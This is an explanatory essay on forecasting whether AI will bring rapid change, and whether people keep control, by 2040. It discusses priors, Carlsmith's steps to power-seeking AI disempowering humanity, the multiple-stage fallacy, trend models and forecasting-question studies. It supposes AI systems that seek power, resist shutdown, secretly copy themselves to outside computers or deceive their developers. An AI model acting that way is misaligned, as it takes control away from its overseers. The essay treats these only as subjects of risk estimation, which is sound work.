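MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, argued that we are very unlikely to be. He calls a time influential if money or effort spent directly on doing good achieves more at that time than at others. If civilisation lasts for n centuries, one of them is the most influential, so he gives ours a prior of 1/n. His rough estimate of n is a million. Even if only the first tenth of those centuries are candidates, the prior is 1 in 100,000, and raising it to 10% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about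 10,000. He estimates that a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a ratio of about 3, and he doubts that informal arguments about AI can be thousands of times stronger than that.

A low prior alone does not make a claim suspicious. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet people rightly believe the order they see dealt. If the cards come out in perfect order, though, they should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. MacAskill thinks that the claim to live at the most influential time resembles the perfect order, because bad reasoning is a more likely explanation for the claim than its truth. People have made similar claims before. In *Are We Living At The Hinge Of History?*, MacAskill (2020) quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to unify China because this was "the one moment in ten thousand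 ages". The moment was important, since the ruler did unify China, but there have been many other important moments in the centuries since.

In reply to the 2019 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the prior should favour early periods instead of giving every century an equal share. Human extinction, or an event that fixes a society's values for good, can happen only once, so if it happens early it cannot happen later. Laplace's rule takes this into account. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, so the rule gives this century a chance of about 1 in 2,000. Ord would rather count lives than years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% under a variant of the rule that he prefers. Ordinary evidence could then take it above 10%.

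MacAskill answered that they were talking about different claims. Ord's prior was for an event happening this century, whereas his own was for this century being the most influential of all. For that kind of claim, he argued, Laplace's rule gives absurd results. The first person ever to live would have to give themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person in history, even if they knew that billions more were coming. The probabilities don't add up either. If only three people ever live, the chances of being the most influential come to

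1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

although one of the three must be the most influential. MacAskill also objected that the answer depends on the start date, and that the rule would give the same chance to "someone's values become permanent" and "fascist values become permanent", although the first includes the second.

Ord agreed that he would not use Laplace's rule to find the strongest of a known number of people, but said he would use it for events that rule out later ones. To deal with the last objection, he suggested estimating how long each kind of event would take to have an even chance of happening, which is the number b in Davidson's formula. He also thought that MacAskill's method led to too strong a conclusion. MacAskill had reached his million centuries by assuming a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts for a trillion years. That assumption is compatible with a 50%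 chance of extinction this century, yet the method would make such a decisive century almost impossible.

Another commenter favoured a simplicity prior, with a mixture of rising, falling and level patterns of influence. This gave about a 1% chance that the most influential moment would fall in the next ten centuries, which the commenter raised to 2% because early events shape later ones. People disagreed about which patterns were simple, and one reply questioned whether equal shares up to an arbitrary end date were any simpler than a steady decline.

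MacAskill and Ord are each right about their own question. One commenter compared the difference to that between the first year in which someone is named Steve and the year with the most Steves. The first Steve probably comes early in the history of names, but the peak could come at any time. Mogensen (2022) argues in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous, and criticises both of his main arguments.

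The 2040 question is about human-level AI and a loss of control over it. Each would be a first-time event if it happened, so a prior that favours early periods is more suitable. A forecaster does not have to divide the probability of rapid change by the number of centuries still to come. MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000 becomes relevant if the forecaster also claims that nothing in the vast future will matter as much. After allowing for general facts, such as how early in history we live and how fast the economy is growing, he raised the chance of that to between 0.1% and 1%.

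### Ignorance as a number

All of these rules give a definite probability. Norton thinks this is a mistake when someone is completely ignorant, because no set of probabilities can represent knowing nothing.

He borrows an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain and nobody knows which. Someone with no information has no more reason to believe "France" than "Ireland", or than "the British Isles", which means Ireland or Great Britain. They should therefore believe "Ireland" and "the British Isles" to the same degree. Those degrees of belief can't be probabilities, because the probability of the British Isles is the sum of the probabilities of Ireland and Great Britain, and neither of those is zero.

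Norton keeps the principle of indifference, which is usually judged faulty, and drops the assumption that belief must follow the rules of probability. In his system, a completely ignorant person gives the same value, "I" for ignorance, to every claim that is neither certain nor impossible. These values cannot be added up, and Bayes' rule does not change them when evidence arrives. Norton accepts this as an accurate description of ignorance, but a forecaster who wants to learn from evidence cannot use this value. Some philosophers use a range of probabilities instead, though Norton does not think a range fully represents ignorance.

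Norton's objection is strongest against equal shares. When someone gives each of the five answers to the 2040 question 20% because they have no idea, the 20% comes entirely from the number of answers, though it looks like a judgement about AI. The objection also applies to Laplace, who spread his belief equally over p when he could have spread it equally over the logarithm of p or over the expected wait. It is weaker against Davidson, who draws on how long some other research goals took. Anyone who thinks he has misread that record can argue with him. Norton accepts equal probabilities when people know enough to identify the right list of possibilities, as they do with a die.

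### Choosing a prior and showing its effect

A prior should match the kind of question, and some of its inputs deserve more testing than others:

| Kind of question | Suitable prior | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Which of several interchangeable outcomes will occur, as with a die? | Equal shares | The list of outcomes |
| How big or how long, when the scale is unknown? | Equal shares over the logarithm | The upper and lower limits |
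| Which outcome, when an average or a total is well established? | Maximum entropy | The list, and the average or total |
| Which law or trend fits? | Simplicity | The way of describing the hypotheses |
| When will people first achieve something they are working on? | Semi-informative | The first-trial chance, the start date and the definition of a trial |
| Which of a known number of periods will have the most of something? | One in the number of periods | The number of periods |

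Davidson's study left him distrustful of priors chosen for their simplicity or symmetry, and he recommends basing a prior on reference classes wherever possible, even poor ones. This is good advice for most questions about AI because it shifts the disagreement from which rule is most elegant to how long hard research takes, which people can collect more data on.

Whatever the prior, a forecaster should report the result with its inputs and show how it changes when they do. For human-level AI by 2040, the report might say, "The probability is 3.7%, assuming yearly trials since 1956 and a 1/300 chance of success in the first year. With a 1/1000 chance it is 1.3%, and with a 1/100 chance and trials starting in 2012 it is 11%. Counting research effort or computing power instead of years would raise all three estimates."

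It also helps to show how much of the difference would remain after new evidence. Suppose that progress in AI is 20 times more probable if human-level AI will arrive by 2040 than if it won't. With this invented ratio, the three priors of 1.3%, 3.7% and 11% become 21%, 43% and 71%. Like the two doctors with different starting points, forecasters who agree about this evidence would still disagree about the probability, but they would know it was because they had different views of how hard human-level AI looked at the start.

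These figures are not probabilities of rapid change, because rapid change also requires time for human-level AI to affect the world. They also don't help divide the probability of rapid change between scenarios where people are in control and scenarios where they are not, because there are no trials of that question to count. A forecaster could start with even odds for lack of anything better, but should give that reason and repeat the calculation with odds of 4:1 and 1:4.

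## Estimating from parts and trends that have a record

A prior like Davidson's leaves out, by design, how fast AI is improving. Forecasters can add that evidence by breaking a scenario into parts. Nobody has seen AI transform the world, but people have measured the progress of AI systems for years and have watched many other technologies speed up or level off.

### Asteroids

Astronomers have never seen an asteroid a kilometre wide hit the Earth, yet they can estimate how often it happens. They start with small impacts, which are common. US government satellites detect the flash when an asteroid breaks up in the atmosphere, and by July 2018 a public database listed 748 of these events. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) found that the energies of the impacts fit a power law over roughly a thousandfold range. Under a power law, multiplying the size by a given factor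 always divides the frequency by the same amount:

rate of impacts wider than D = rate of impacts wider than D₀ × (D/D₀)⁻ᵇ

A common value for b is 2.7, which makes impacts about 500 times rarer for every tenfold increase in width.

Extending this line from 10 metres to a kilometre would be risky, so astronomers also use a physical model. They estimate the number of large asteroids near the Earth from telescope surveys, and the chance of a collision from their orbits. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) estimates that about 830 are wider than a kilometre. Each has roughly a 1 in 500 chance of hitting the Earth in a million years, so one should hit every 570,000 to 660,000 years. The same model gives one impact every 40 years for objects wider than 10 metres. Because the real curve bends, someone who extended that figure to a kilometre with the power law would expect an impact only every 10 million years, an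 interval about 16 times too long.

Even here the evidence conflicts. Chow and Brown (2025), in *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, counted 14 objects wider than 7.5 metres that hit the atmosphere in 30 years, about ten times as many as telescope surveys imply. They found no sign that the extra objects came from a larger asteroid breaking up near the Earth in the past 10,000 years. Cheng and Scolnic (2026), in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, found that the impact rates in four records for the Earth were between 2 and 21 times those in their simulations. They think comets may explain part of the gap.

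A tenfold error is small compared with the thousandfold spread between reference classes for extinction from AI. The method works for asteroids because gravity acts on large and small ones alike, there are plenty of small cases, telescopes provide a second count, and forecasts don't affect an asteroid's path. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the method does not carry over to AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it. They are right about the question as a whole, because small AI accidents mostly involve systems that people can switch off, and counting them is little help in judging systems that people can't. But a forecaster may still find a record for some of the steps that lead to a loss of control.

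### Carlsmith's six steps

If a scenario needs several things to happen, its probability is the product of their probabilities, provided that each one assumes the earlier ones have happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this rule to estimate the chance that AI systems will destroy most of humanity's long-term potential, an existential catastrophe, by 2070. He considers systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy.

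| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that will | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
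| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. The fifth row comes closest to "rapid change with people not in control" in the 2040 question, although his deadline is 30 years later and people could lose control in other ways.

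Small changes to the probability of each step can change the result a lot. If each of the first five probabilities rises by ten percentage points, the result is 12%, and if each falls by ten points, it is 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Even when every step is likely, multiplying lowers the combined probability faster than most people expect. Six steps with a 90% chance each have only a 53% chance of all happening.

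The method lets people see which step they disagree on and look for evidence about it. The first step depends on how fast AI improves, which people can measure. For the fifth, Carlsmith considers how societies have dealt with other dangerous technologies. Some countries built fewer nuclear reactors after well-known accidents, and people have refrained from cloning humans. These cases are evidence that people can correct course, but AI, unlike a reactor, might try to stop people from shutting it down. The third step has hardly any record, and Carlsmith's 40% for it is a judgement.

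### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put the chance of nomination at 75%.

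Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this case to describe how people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. They may forget that some stages can be bypassed. Silver's last stage was a party convention fight, which never happened because Trump already had enough delegates. People also prefer moderate probabilities to extreme ones, so each extra stage lowers the result, which gives a sceptic a motive to add more.

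The hardest part is estimating each stage as if the earlier ones had already happened. Suppose there was an even chance that Trump's support was solid, giving him a 90% chance at each stage, or fragile, giving him 10%. Before the contest, his chance at each stage is 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the stages are not independent, because they all depend on how solid his support is. If it is solid, he has a 53% chance of passing all six, so his overall chance is about half of that, or 27%. Once he has passed four stages, his support is almost certainly solid, so his chance at each remaining stage rises from 50% to about 90%, and his chance of passing both is 81%.

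Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method. Jeff Kaufman disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death will be revived. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and saw only one realistic route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. He accepts that it is hard to fully imagine that several surprising things have already happened. But he points out that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of steps to predict how many people will buy something, and do much better than they would with a single guess.

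That example supports the method mainly where each step has data. A shop can count how many visitors put something in a basket and how many of those pay, but nobody can count how often societies have contained a power-seeking AI.

Carlsmith anticipated the objection and answered that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to go right, and that some outcomes do need many steps. He repeated his estimate with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also estimated how likely things were to go well, and got about 95%. These checks are weaker than they look, because he was used to the six steps and had tried to make all his answers agree. He would add a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe outside his six steps.

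When a scenario could come about by several routes, a forecaster can estimate each one separately and combine the results. If one route to a loss of control has a 5% chance and an independent one has 4%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96, or 8.8%. This method can also produce an overestimate, since someone who lists twenty independent routes ends up at 46% even if each gets only 3%. It helps to estimate the whole scenario directly as well, and to investigate any large gap between the two answers.

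### Extending a trend

Carlsmith's first step is about when people can build certain AI systems, and forecasters usually answer such questions by extending a trend. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which Kokotajlo helped make, uses the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. Under Laplace's rule, which leads to the same guess, a seven-year-old trend has about a one in three chance of lasting the 14 years to the end of 2040, and a 70-year-old trend has about a five in six chance. The rule is only a default, and a forecaster who knows of a coming shortage of chips or electricity should take it into account.

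The scale of the graph matters as much as the length of the trend. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put the annual revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion and said it was growing about 4.1-fold each year, so a year earlier it was about $5 billion. On an ordinary graph, a straight line through those two points adds $15 billion a year and reaches about $110 billion after six years. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so a straight line means that revenue keeps growing 4.1-fold each year and reaches about $95 trillion after six years, which would be most of the world economy.

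A logarithmic scale makes sense for something that grows in proportion to its size, such as a company that invests its revenue in expansion. But no scale shows where growth will stop. The AI Futures Project gives this extrapolation some weight but admits it is somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

Some trends may curve upwards even on a logarithmic scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", the length of the software tasks they can complete at a set success rate, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, its graph is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The AI Futures Project prefers a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last, because an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.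 Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates coding was late 2029 with the curve and 2034 with the straight line. With the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, even the straight line gave 2030.

### How often technologies jump off their trends

Sometimes a technology leaps far ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020, measured these jumps in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would normally have taken 100 years, so the invention arrived 95 years early. The group checked 38 trends:

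| Size of jump | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|
| More than 10 years of progress | 20 |
| More than 100 years of progress | 15 |
| More than 100 years, and clearly off the earlier trend | 12 |

Only ten events caused all the jumps in the last row, because some affected more than one trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event as adding more progress than another century on the old trend would have. In one of the biggest jumps it reports, nuclear weapons added about 7,000 years of progress, at the earlier rate, in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, added about 2,000 years of progress in message speed.

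The group chose trends that it expected to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a rough upper limit for technology in general. The average trend had about one large, clear jump per thousand years, which implies a 1.4% chance in 14 years. That may be too low for modern technologies, because some of the records go back thousands of years and are very sparse in the early centuries. The study included two AI trends: the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the error rate in an image recognition contest where AlexNet made a famous advance in 2012. Neither trend jumped by more than ten years of progress.

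Whether a change counts as a jump can depend on the shape of the expected trend. When the group assumed linear or exponential growth, it found eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship between 1637 and 1876. It found no jumps of more than ten years when it assumed a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential one.

Trends can also change speed without much of a jump. The number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon afterwards. For the 2040 question, a change of speed may matter more than a jump, because AI systems that help develop AI could speed up the trend and limits on chips or money could slow it down. The present trend could also bring rapid change without a jump or a change of speed, if it is fast enough and lasts.

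### Models of causes

To predict when a trend will speed up or slow down, forecasters model what drives it. An early approach to forecasting AI compared computers with the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010, when he thought computers would match the brain's speed. He later changed the date to 2040. Around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used similar reasoning to reach dates in the late 2020s.

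In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the brain and when developers would have that much, counting improvements in software as extra computing power. The median date was 2050 for AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. A later model by Davidson added the effect of AI on AI research and gave a date of 2040 for human-level AI. Computing power and software then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with the newer data his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

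These models estimate the growth of computing power and the improvement of software from data. They rely on judgement for the claim that an AI system needs about as much computing as a brain, and for much of the estimate of how much computing a brain does. Narayanan and Kapoor call such assumptions far more tenuous than those behind asteroid forecasts, and say the assumptions don't help to predict a loss of control. The AI Futures Project thinks the approach has a surprisingly good record, mainly because Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts have held up better than those of most of their contemporaries. That is a small sample, and the first date Moravec predicted was wrong.

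The AI Futures Model replaces the brain with METR's time horizons. It has three stages:

1. AI systems become able to do all of an AI company's coding. The model extends the time-horizon trend and adjusts it for the growth of computing power and staff and for the help that AI already gives.
2. The systems acquire "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until they match the best human researcher.
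3. They improve themselves without human researchers, while good ideas become harder to find.

The time horizons and the past growth of computing power come from data. The makers had to guess what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, and Kokotajlo was unsure whether it was a month or a hundred years. They estimated how fast research taste improves from how quickly AI systems had passed through the range of human ability on other measures. They say many of the remaining inputs are intuitive guesses.

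The third stage shows how much a guess can affect a forecast. Suppose AI systems have doubled the speed of AI research in one year, and that only their research taste improves from then on. If each further doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take a little over three years. If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten doublings take 26 years. The project's earlier model, published with *AI 2027*, used a typical value of about 0.7. The new model's typical value is 1.2, but in 38% of its simulations the doublings still get faster.

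With typical inputs, the new model's date for AI that outperforms the best human coders was also about five years later, December 2031 instead of January 2027. New data explains only part of this change. About two of the five years came from assuming a smaller effect of AI on AI research, partly to account for diminishing returns the makers had overlooked and to fix a bug they found in the old model. Another two came from projecting slower growth in computing power and staff, and from counting the computing power that experiments need.

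These revisions have moved dates both later and earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, and a later update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. A forecaster can use the model to see which inputs matter, but should not treat a median date as a measurement. Automated coding is only an early step towards rapid change, and the model does not cover whether people stay in control.

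### When the model itself is wrong

Eli Lifland, another of the model's makers, moved his own median for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for mistakes nobody had found and for possible shortages of training data. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a formula for this kind of correction:

total probability = P(event if the model is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

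Suppose a model gives a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is 5%. The total chance is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.05%. That is about 500 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

A 1% chance of serious error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if they all faced the same scrutiny as leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The underlying theory can also be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity produces heat inside it.

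A safety study for a particle accelerator in New York state put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to about 0.3%. The argument relied partly on the Earth and the Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind. After the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this reasoning was flawed because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected the argument and got a lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument is therefore a reason to check it again, but is not in itself evidence of danger.

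It is hard to choose a figure for the risk if the model is wrong. If that figure is 0.1% instead of 5% in the first example, the total is only 11 times the model's estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can supply this figure, so a forecaster who allows for error is guessing again. That is true, but a forecaster who leaves the term out is also guessing, in this case that the model cannot be wrong. A sensible choice is the probability the forecaster would have given without the model. A second, independent argument also helps. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, both fail only once in 10,000 cases, and the total in the first example drops from 500 to about 6 in a million.

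The correction for model error matters most when the model's estimate is extreme. If a model gives 10% and the forecaster would otherwise have said 20%, a 20% chance that the model is wrong raises the estimate only to 12%. But suppose extending present trends gives a 1% chance of a stall in AI by 2040. If a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that those trends will mislead, and would otherwise have put the chance of a stall at 25%, the estimate should rise to about 8%.

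## Finding evidence that separates the scenarios

Forecasters who can't separate two scenarios by their weirdness can still use evidence that is more probable under one than the other. Their main work is therefore to find observations with likelihood ratios far from 1.

### Updating the 2040 forecast

Suppose a forecaster has set starting probabilities for the five answers and then learns that AI systems have passed forecasts on benchmarks, standard tests of ability, years early. For example, Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that they would score 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but they scored 53% a year before then.

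The forecaster judges how probable such early results would be under each answer, multiplies by the prior, and divides each product by their total, 0.41:

| Answer | Prior | Probability of the observation | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1% |
| Gradual spread | 35% | 0.30 | 0.105 | 26% |
| Rapid change, people in control | 25% | 0.60 | 0.150 | 37% |
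| Rapid change, people not in control | 20% | 0.60 | 0.120 | 29% |
| None of these | 10% | 0.30 | 0.030 | 7% |

The total probability of rapid change rises from 45% to 66%, but the odds between its two versions stay at 5:4 because the forecaster thinks the observation is equally probable under both. A test score measures what an AI system can do, and in this calculation it gives no evidence about whether people can still direct or stop the system.

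The likelihoods are illustrative, and people could reasonably dispute most of them. Only their ratios matter, so halving all five would change nothing. Changing one at a time has these effects:

| Changed likelihood | Stall | Gradual spread | Rapid, in control | Rapid, not in control | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1% | 26% | 37% | 29% | 7% |
| Gradual spread, 0.6 | 1% | 41% | 29% | 23% | 6% |
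| Gradual spread, 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 44% | 35% | 9% |
| Stall, 0.2 | 5% | 25% | 35% | 28% | 7% |
| Rapid change with people in control, 0.5 | 1% | 27% | 32% | 31% | 8% |

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably favour the second row, since they think AI can progress rapidly but spread gradually. The fourth row is for someone who thinks AI could easily improve quickly for a few years and then stall. The last row is for someone who thinks surprisingly fast progress leaves less time to make AI safe, so it is a slightly bad sign for control. The figure for "none of these" is only a placeholder.

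Repeating the update for every benchmark would be a mistake. The FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro results probably have the same cause, so counting them as two separate observations with the same likelihoods would put the probability of rapid change too high, at 80%. Todd says that in early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, and often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Once a forecaster knows that the speed-up lasted, another early benchmark result is likely under almost any scenario, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

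### Writing predictions down first

Benchmark results are easy to find, but other observations would separate the scenarios better. A forecaster can look for them by listing things that might happen by a certain date and writing down, in advance, how probable each would be under each scenario. The figures here are also invented:

| Observation by 2030 | Gradual spread | Rapid, in control | Rapid, not in control |
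|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems do most of the research at a leading AI company | 15% | 60% | 60% |
| Most firms still take years to adopt AI systems that could do their work | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Researchers have a reliable test for AI systems that hide their intentions | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The first two observations help to separate gradual spread from rapid change, but only the third would help to predict whether people stay in control. If researchers develop such a test, the odds that people stay in control under rapid change rise from 5:4 to 25:8, or from 56% to 76%. If they don't, the chance falls to 44%.

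It is important for the forecaster to estimate how likely an event would be under each scenario before it happens, because people can interpret many events either way. Suppose an AI company catches one of its systems secretly copying itself to outside computers and shuts it down. A worried observer will point out that the system tried to escape, and a calmer one that people stopped it. Neither can work out how far to update without estimating how often such incidents would happen if people were going to keep control of AI, and how often if they weren't.

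A few years without an AI disaster are also evidence, but often weak evidence, like a run of correct forecasts that nothing will happen this year. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories about Vladimir Putin. In one, each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, and in the other the chance is zero. If both theories start at 50%, sending three new types of weapon without a strike lowers the probability of the first only to 48.5%.

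### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a systematic way to find informative observations. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them specialists in AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of these events that branches on whether each one happens.

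The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question, and later spent about 20 minutes on each of a small selection. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if that event happened. They did the same for ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Eleven experts rated a few questions each.

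To compare questions, McCaslin and colleagues used a measure called the value of information:

value = P(yes) × shift if yes + P(no) × shift if no

The "shift" is how far the answer would move the forecaster's probability of extinction, measured on a scale from information theory. An event has little value if it almost certainly won't happen or if it wouldn't change the forecast. The researchers divided the result by the value of a question that would remove all uncertainty, so a score of 5% means the answer should remove 5% of the uncertainty on average.

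Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, which is unlikely to have arisen by chance (p = 0.025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.10).

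| Event | Score from superforecasters | Score from experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel or the internet | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2030, experts think a virus that could wipe out humanity will be feasible and cheap to make | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2030, investigators of a costly incident conclude that a top laboratory's AI system was deceptive | 1.0% | 0.9% |
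| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and, by the available tests, aligned with what people want | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters all put the chance of extinction below 1% and learned most from evidence of concrete harm. The experts, who averaged 17%, also cared about whether anyone had succeeded in aligning AI. The institute found a similar split when it brought worried and sceptical forecasters together for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*.

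These scores are fragile. One superforecaster gave the first event in the table a 0.5% chance, but said the event would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25%, and without it the group's average for the event would be about 0.5%. The comparison with popular questions is also a fairly easy test, since people choose those for interest rather than for what they reveal about extinction. The scores also depend on people predicting their own future opinions. Several superforecasters at first gave conditional forecasts that contradicted their other answers, and nobody can check whether they will change their minds as they predicted until the first questions resolve in 2030. The study is better evidence that expert interviews produce useful questions than that any particular question is the best.

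Unlike benchmark scores, several of the events bear on control. The experts thought a deceptive AI system by 2030 was 66% likely, and seeing one would multiply their estimated probability of extinction by only 1.1 on average. The superforecasters thought it was 32% likely, and seeing one would multiply their estimate by 3.2. People who already expect an event learn less if it happens than if it doesn't. The experts said their estimate would fall by about 40% if, by 2050, developers had not had to shut down a power-seeking system.

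### Grading AI 2027

A detailed scenario can also supply predictions to check. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, contains many dates and numbers. Kokotajlo writes down a concrete path for the future, waits, and checks whether the world is roughly following it. If it is, he estimates how fast the world is moving along that path and adjusts the later dates.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. In July, they added that newer data pointed to about 75%. A pace of 100% means exactly on schedule. If something happens 16 months after the start instead of the predicted 12, the pace is 75%.

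In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. That transition starts in January, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, 21 months become 32, so the transition would run from December 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Individual results varied widely around the 65%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario's prediction was that AI systems would go from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached only 74.5%. Revenue grew faster than predicted. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, against a prediction of $18 billion. For September 2026, Todd puts Anthropic's annual revenue at about $65 billion, against the predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company.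 The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as benchmarks and revenue, and got between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they considered a worse measure.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. It no longer counted some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the change of method may explain part of the increase.

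Giving a pace figure assumes that the world is following the scenario's path, only at a different speed. In the scenario, China's government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this does not seem to have happened, and it may never happen, in which case a pace figure cannot describe it. The writers are also grading their own predictions. An outside check in the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was even more favourable and found progress only about a month behind the scenario, though it noted that these early predictions were the easiest to verify.

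In November 2026, AI progress was ahead of the scenario on one measure. After studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that test scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI itself now caused about 80% of the extra speed. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up the scenario had predicted for five months later. Three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. If the chance had been 40% under a rival model, the observation would favour the rival by more than 10 to 1. All of the forecasters now think that an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down.

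This evidence bears on whether AI systems will take over the work of improving AI, so it should separate gradual spread from rapid change better than a benchmark score does. But it comes from one company, and METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR also ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but its public report omits the evidence, as 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) points out.

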